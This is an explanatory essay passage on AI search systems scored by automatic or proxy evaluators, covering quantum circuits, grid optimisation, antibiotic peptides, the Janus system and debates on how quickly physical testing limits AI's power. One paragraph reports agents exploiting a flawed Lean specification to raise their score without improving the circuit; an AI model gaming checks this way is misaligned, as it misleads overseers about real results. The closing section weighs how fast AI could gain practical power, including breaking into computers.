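Algorithms are the clearest example of a technology that can be scored automatically. Compilers come close, at least when the aim is a smaller program. Software security can also be scored this way, because running a test can show whether a suspected flaw is real.

In logistics, an evaluator can score a route just by adding up distances. Novikov and colleagues report that the company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to find routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous, heavily optimized ones, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. That is a large improvement for such well-studied routes. If the 10.4% refers to distance, the old routes totalled roughly 144,000 kilometres a year, a fairly small operation that one or two long-distance trucks could cover.

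### Quantum algorithms

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. To simulate 50 qubits exactly, an ordinary computer generally has to track about 10^15 numbers, and each additional qubit doubles this. Most useful quantum algorithms need far more than 50 qubits, so an evaluator can't simply run them.

One solution is to limit the search to circuits that an ordinary computer can check. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search with an independent evaluator on eight building blocks for quantum algorithms. On seven, the search reduced both the number of qubits and the number of the most resource-intensive operations. On the eighth, it found a new design for a step in number theory that offers a better trade-off between the two. *Agentic AI for Discovering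 Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes another evolutionary search, for circuits that keep working when some of their parts fail. Its evaluator checks this fault tolerance exhaustively.

Tests get slow again when the evaluator has to simulate or run a quantum program. *Toward Quantum Software Automation* (2026) reports a run of OpenEvolve on software that reduces the effect of hardware errors. OpenEvolve found three improvements in 100 iterations, the best of which cut the running time by 19.9%, but testing each change required a slow simulation or execution.

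Google DeepMind avoided simulation by using proofs. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) wrote each problem as a file for the proof assistant Lean. The file specifies what the circuit must do, how accurate it must be and how to calculate its cost. AI agents had to supply a circuit, a claimed cost, and proofs that both were correct. Lean can check these proofs without running the circuit, so the number of qubits no longer limits what the agents can try.

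Resource use in this table is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that is resource-intensive on error-corrected machines.

| Problem | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing an arcsine to about seven digits | Over 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | Over 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows a fast particle | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
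| A chemical reaction driven by light | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

On the fusion problem, most of the gain came from changing how the circuit describes the electrons. The earlier method used their momenta throughout and had to allow for impossible arrangements, with many electrons crowded into one place. The new circuit uses positions for part of the calculation. Because no more than two electrons can share a point, it doesn't have to allow for most of the crowded arrangements. It takes 12.8 times fewer steps, each with 1.42 times as many T gates, so it uses about nine times fewer T gates overall. It also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650, which accounts for the rest of the 11.8-fold reduction.

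The largest reduction in this project was for arcsine, the problem with the fastest test, though the comparison is with a method published in 2018. Most of the reduction came before the agents needed Lean. They first searched a restricted class of circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10^5, 260 times lower than the 2018 figure. Lean then let them use a wider class of circuits, which reduced the cost by another 11%.

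Shirobokov and colleagues let each researcher set up a team of agents, and the teams decided how to search, so none of these results came from a fixed evolutionary search. As in evolutionary search, though, new teams could start from earlier solutions, because a wiki stored the best verified circuit for each problem. By default, a new circuit replaced the stored one only if its cost was at least 5% lower. The teams also met in online conferences every four hours to criticize each other's ideas. On the three scientific problems, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute, on average, 61% of the cost reduction to ideas from within a team, 24% to the conferences and 15% to the wiki.

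The agents also exploited a flaw in how a specification counted one kind of gate, which improved the official score without improving the circuit. Lean had correctly checked the proof, but the flawed specification made it a proof of the wrong statement, so people had to rewrite the specification.

Today's quantum computers can't run the three scientific simulations. According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), an account of the work by Gu and colleagues, they have only hundreds to thousands of qubits, which are very prone to errors. The circuits in the table need error-corrected qubits, each of which combines many physical ones. The fusion circuit would use 4,338 error-corrected qubits and about 10^11 T gates, while Shirobokov and colleagues expect the first error-corrected machines to run about a million operations. Even the enzyme circuit would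 need roughly a thousand times that many operations.

AlphaEvolve has produced one quantum result that ran on a real machine. Novikov and colleagues report that it suggested circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow processor, with errors ten times lower than those of conventionally optimized circuits. These circuits could be useful immediately because they were designed for an existing machine.

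### Where a computer scores a model of the real thing

Many engineering fields have good equations for the objects they study, and a computer can use them to score a design. The score is only as accurate as the equations and the measurements that go into them. The table separates improvements to a calculation from improvements to a physical object.

| Field | What improved | Calculation or physical thing? | Who reports it |
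|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Solutions that meet all the limits rose from 14% to over 88% | Calculation | Google |
| Lithography | A simulation runs several times faster | Calculation | Google, for its customer Substrate |
| Forces between atoms | Models train and run about four times faster | Calculation | Google and its customer Schrödinger |
| Aerodynamics | Neural networks estimate a car's drag without a full simulation | Calculation | Elrefaie and colleagues |
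| Fusion control | A controller held plasma in chosen shapes | Physical experiment | Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center |

The grid problem is to find the cheapest way to set each generator's output without overloading a line or letting the voltage leave its safe range. Google had trained a neural network to propose answers, but 86% of them broke at least one limit. AlphaEvolve improved the network so that fewer than 12% do. Other software still has to repair those answers, so the improvement saves computation. Novikov and colleagues don't report that any grid has used the new version or that anyone's electricity has become cheaper or more reliable.

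Lithography uses light to print circuits onto silicon. Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, simulates this process to predict the pattern the light will leave. A faster simulation lets its engineers study larger areas of a chip, but they still have to print the pattern and measure it.

Schrödinger's gain is similar. Its technical lead for machine learning, Gabriel Marques, says companies could screen molecules "in days rather than months". A fourfold speed-up would shorten two months to about 15 days, so the larger savings he describes probably depend on other improvements too. Companies use screening only to choose which molecules to make. If a company then needs ten years of trials, saving a month and a half at the start hardly changes when patients get the drug.

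The aerodynamic networks learned from simulations, so they inherit any errors in those simulations. They may also be inaccurate for cars shaped very differently from the 8,000 designs, and a search for unusual shapes would soon produce such cars. Their developers presented them as a way to explore designs early, before detailed simulations and wind-tunnel tests.

The fusion result went furthest towards a physical test, although it used reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary code search. Google DeepMind trained a controller in a simulator and then used it to adjust the 19 magnetic coils of a real reactor. The controller held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. Each experiment lasted at most three seconds, and the reactor did not produce useful power. In 2025 the company announced plans with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to search for ways to run that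 firm's next reactor, using a simulator with reinforcement learning or systems such as AlphaEvolve.

### Where physical tests decide

Physical tests are slow for different reasons, only some of which are easy to change. In a standard test of an antibiotic, the bacteria need 16 to 20 hours to grow, however quickly a robot can fill the dishes. It may take years to learn whether a drug for a slowly progressing disease helps.

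Materials often have to last much longer than is practical to test. Power-plant steel must resist slow stretching at high temperature for 100,000 hours or more. Engineers usually test it for a shorter time and extrapolate, which can give the wrong answer if the steel later starts to weaken in a new way. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science ran one slow-stretching test for more than 40 years.

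Chip factories face the problem of long chains of edits described in the previous section. A wafer of advanced chips takes about three months to go through hundreds of manufacturing steps. Engineers can try different settings on many wafers at once, but if they need the finished chips before choosing the next settings, they get only about four rounds a year. They measure wafers between steps to get some answers sooner.

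Simulation can replace many wind-tunnel tests of aircraft wings, but not the flight tests needed for certification. According to Boeing, its engineers tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Better simulation was the main reason. But flight tests and certification took ten months for the 767 and 20 for the 787. The 787 was a more novel aircraft and had to meet stricter rules, so this stage may well have taken even longer without the simulations.

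### Antibiotics ranked in hours

Google DeepMind's search for new antibiotics is a recent example of fast ranking followed by slow testing. Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (*Google Antigravity*, October 2026) describe how AI agents can find and rank antimicrobial peptides in hours. These peptides are short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that kill or stop bacteria. The system uses a protein language model to predict what millions of unstudied sequences do, then examines the predicted structures of the promising ones.

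The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发* (2026), reports that researchers have already found a new candidate this way. The system predicts that it will act against bacteria that infect the airways, and laboratory tests are still under way. Until they finish, the ranking is a proxy evaluator's opinion. (The agents searched databases with a researcher setting the direction, so this was not evolutionary code search either.)

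The ranking is valuable because making a peptide often costs $200 to $500. Making the 100 top-ranked candidates would cost $20,000 to $50,000, while making a million would cost at least $200 million. But the money is well spent only if the best candidates are ranked near the top.

There is good evidence that such rankings can work. ApexGO, a system from the University of Pennsylvania, starts from an imperfect peptide, proposes small edits and keeps those that a trained model predicts will improve it. This is close to an evolutionary search with a proxy evaluator. *AI tool boosts imperfect antibiotic candidates, with 85% working in lab tests* (2026) reports that most of its candidates acted against bacteria, but this success rate covers only the first physical test. Penn Engineering's *Penn Engineers Create AI Tool to Speed Antibiotic Discovery* adds that the peptides still need work on their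 safety, stability and how long they stay active in the body.

### Correcting a proxy with real results

Liu and colleagues use a protein that glows green to show how a search can exploit a proxy evaluator. They trained a model on sequences close to the natural protein, then searched for sequences the model predicted would glow more brightly. As the search moved away from the natural sequence, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

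Their system, Janus, keeps correcting the proxy during the search. It evolves two populations, one of candidate programs and one of proxy evaluators. A language model writes the evaluators as short programs that encode knowledge of the subject. For a battery, an evaluator might give a lower score to a charging method that overheats the cell. Janus then adjusts the numbers in these programs to fit the real results so far, and favours the evaluators that best pick out the top candidates.

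The proxies only decide which candidates get a real test. Leaving out some details, Janus gives each candidate a priority of

a·p·q + b·p·u + c·n,

where p is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid, q its predicted quality, u the uncertainty of that prediction and n how different it is from earlier candidates. The weights a, b and c are fixed. If the weights are equal and two candidates match in p and n, one with a quality of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.3 goes ahead of one with 0.7 and 0.1. Janus therefore spends some of its tests on finding out where the proxies are wrong. It also sends an occasional candidate straight to the real test, in case all the proxies share the same mistake. No candidate can become a parent until it has passed a real test.

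Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search that had no proxies. The table shows how many real tests each search needed to reach 99% of the proxy-free search's final improvement.

| Task | Without proxies | Janus | Fewer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating colours of light on a chip | 48 | 40 | 17% |
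| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Delivering food that spoils | 29 | 5 | 83% |

Janus saved 59% on average and also finished with better designs on all five tasks. However, Liu and colleagues ran each method only three times per task, and every "real" test was a simulation. The results show that Janus can replace slow simulations with fast ones. Nobody has yet shown that it saves as much when the real test uses a physical battery or reactor, where measurements are noisier and the simulator may be wrong.

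If the battery figures carried over to physical cells, the time saved would depend on the equipment. At four days per test, a laboratory that tests one cell at a time would need 128 days for 32 tests instead of 328 days for 82. A laboratory with 48 test channels could run 32 tests in one round and 82 in two, so it would save only four days, provided the search could propose 48 good candidates at once.

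In 2020 Peter Attia and colleagues tested physical cells to find the best of 224 ways to charge a battery in ten minutes. One program used a cell's first 100 charges to predict when it would wear out, and a second chose which charging methods to test next. The search took 16 days, and they estimate that testing every method until the cells failed would have taken over 500. They then ran some cells to failure to check the ranking. The approach worked because early measurements predicted later wear well. A new type of battery might fail differently, and researchers would then have to run cells to failure again to train a new predictor.

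### Better simulators and automated laboratories

A more accurate simulator makes scores match reality more closely, and the noise calculation in the previous section suggests that this helps more than adding candidates. Gavi's *How generative AI and physics can help design new antibiotics* describes how to do this for peptides by combining AI that generates candidates with physics-based simulations. Such a simulation may be more accurate than a trained model on unfamiliar molecules, because the laws of physics apply to them too. But it takes more computing and covers only the part of the body that somebody has modelled.

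Quantum computers could eventually become better simulators, including for two of the problems that Shirobokov and colleagues chose, one about a drug-metabolizing enzyme and one about fusion. Common approximate methods disagree about which of the enzyme's energy states is lowest, and no ordinary method for the fusion problem is both efficient and open to steady improvement. A quantum computer that solved these problems would give chemists and engineers more trustworthy scores. For now, slow progress in hardware delays these simulators, so this is another case where a physical bottleneck limits work that looks computational.

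Automated laboratories still rely on physical tests but try to run them faster and more often. In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described AI agents connected to laboratory robots. The agents propose molecules, the robots test them, and the results guide the next proposals. The system found proteins that attach very tightly to targets involved in cancer. Attaching tightly is one of the first things a drug of this kind needs to do, and robots can measure it without waiting to see whether a patient recovers.

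Robots remove the delays caused by people, such as nights, weekends and queues for equipment, but they can't make bacteria or tumours grow faster. If an experiment takes one day of handling and four days of growth, a robot that did the handling instantly would only shorten the cycle from five days to four. A laboratory can still learn more in each cycle by running hundreds of experiments side by side.

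The software that interprets the results can also be wrong. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials the robots had made was new. They blamed unreliable automatic analysis of the X-ray data and predictions that overlooked disorder in the crystals.

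### Will physical tests keep progress slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between better AI methods, the products people build with them, and the changes organizations make to use those products. Each stage has its own delays. In areas where mistakes can kill, developers have to learn from real use, but they can't safely have much real use until the product works well.

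One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This is another case of the proxy problem, and it took years of hospital use and an outside study to reveal it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thinks much of that progress depends on a small number of discoveries, such as new ways to measure or edit cells, which AI could make sooner. He accepts that cells grow at their own speed and that some experiments must be done in sequence. He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because so many drugs barely work.

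Statistics supports this last point. To detect a drug's effect reliably, a simple trial needs about

16 × (s/d)²

patients in each group, where d is the average improvement and s is how much patients vary. If d is a fifth of s, that means 400 patients per group. A drug that works twice as well needs 100, and one that works four times as well needs 25. A smaller trial can recruit patients faster and costs less.

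The first COVID-19 vaccines show how a large effect can shorten testing. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial had about 43,000 volunteers, of whom 170 fell ill, only eight of them in the vaccinated group. US regulators authorized the vaccine for emergency use less than five months after that trial began. But cases also accumulated quickly because the disease was spreading fast, and governments spent enormous sums to start manufacturing early. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would have to wait for people in the comparison group to become ill, even if the drug worked perfectly.

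It also matters whether a forecast is about how many discoveries people make or how soon each one becomes useful. If AI let companies start ten times as many good drug trials next year, and enough patients volunteered, ten times as many drugs a year might reach patients after about a decade, but almost nothing would change before then. At the present average of 10.5 years, a drug that entered trials at the start of Amodei's period would gain approval just after it ended. His forecast therefore depends on much shorter trials as well as better drugs, at least for treatments that people can get.

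These physical tests support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the next few years. Faster ranking has not yet shortened the last test for drugs or aircraft, and Janus has worked only on simulations. Their case is weaker over a longer period. Using 2020 methods, Attia's battery search took 16 days instead of more than 500, which suggests that some tests are slow mainly because nobody has found a good early signal. AI could plausibly find many more such signals, though each would first need to be confirmed by slow tests.

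Which view is right affects how fast AI could gain practical power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's surroundings. If they are right, even an AI far better than people at mathematics and programming would gain new physical abilities gradually, and governments and companies would see most of them coming and have years to respond. If Amodei is right, a country or company with the best AI could pull far ahead in medicine, energy and weapons within a few years.

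Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years without new technology, by directing human workers who use existing machines, even before robots could do the work. That figure is speculative, and it depends on organizations letting AI direct them, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt would happen. Still, slow physical trials delay new drugs and aircraft but not better software, better logistics or the ability to break into computers. An AI could use these through existing equipment, so its power could grow quickly even if laboratories stayed as slow as they are now.
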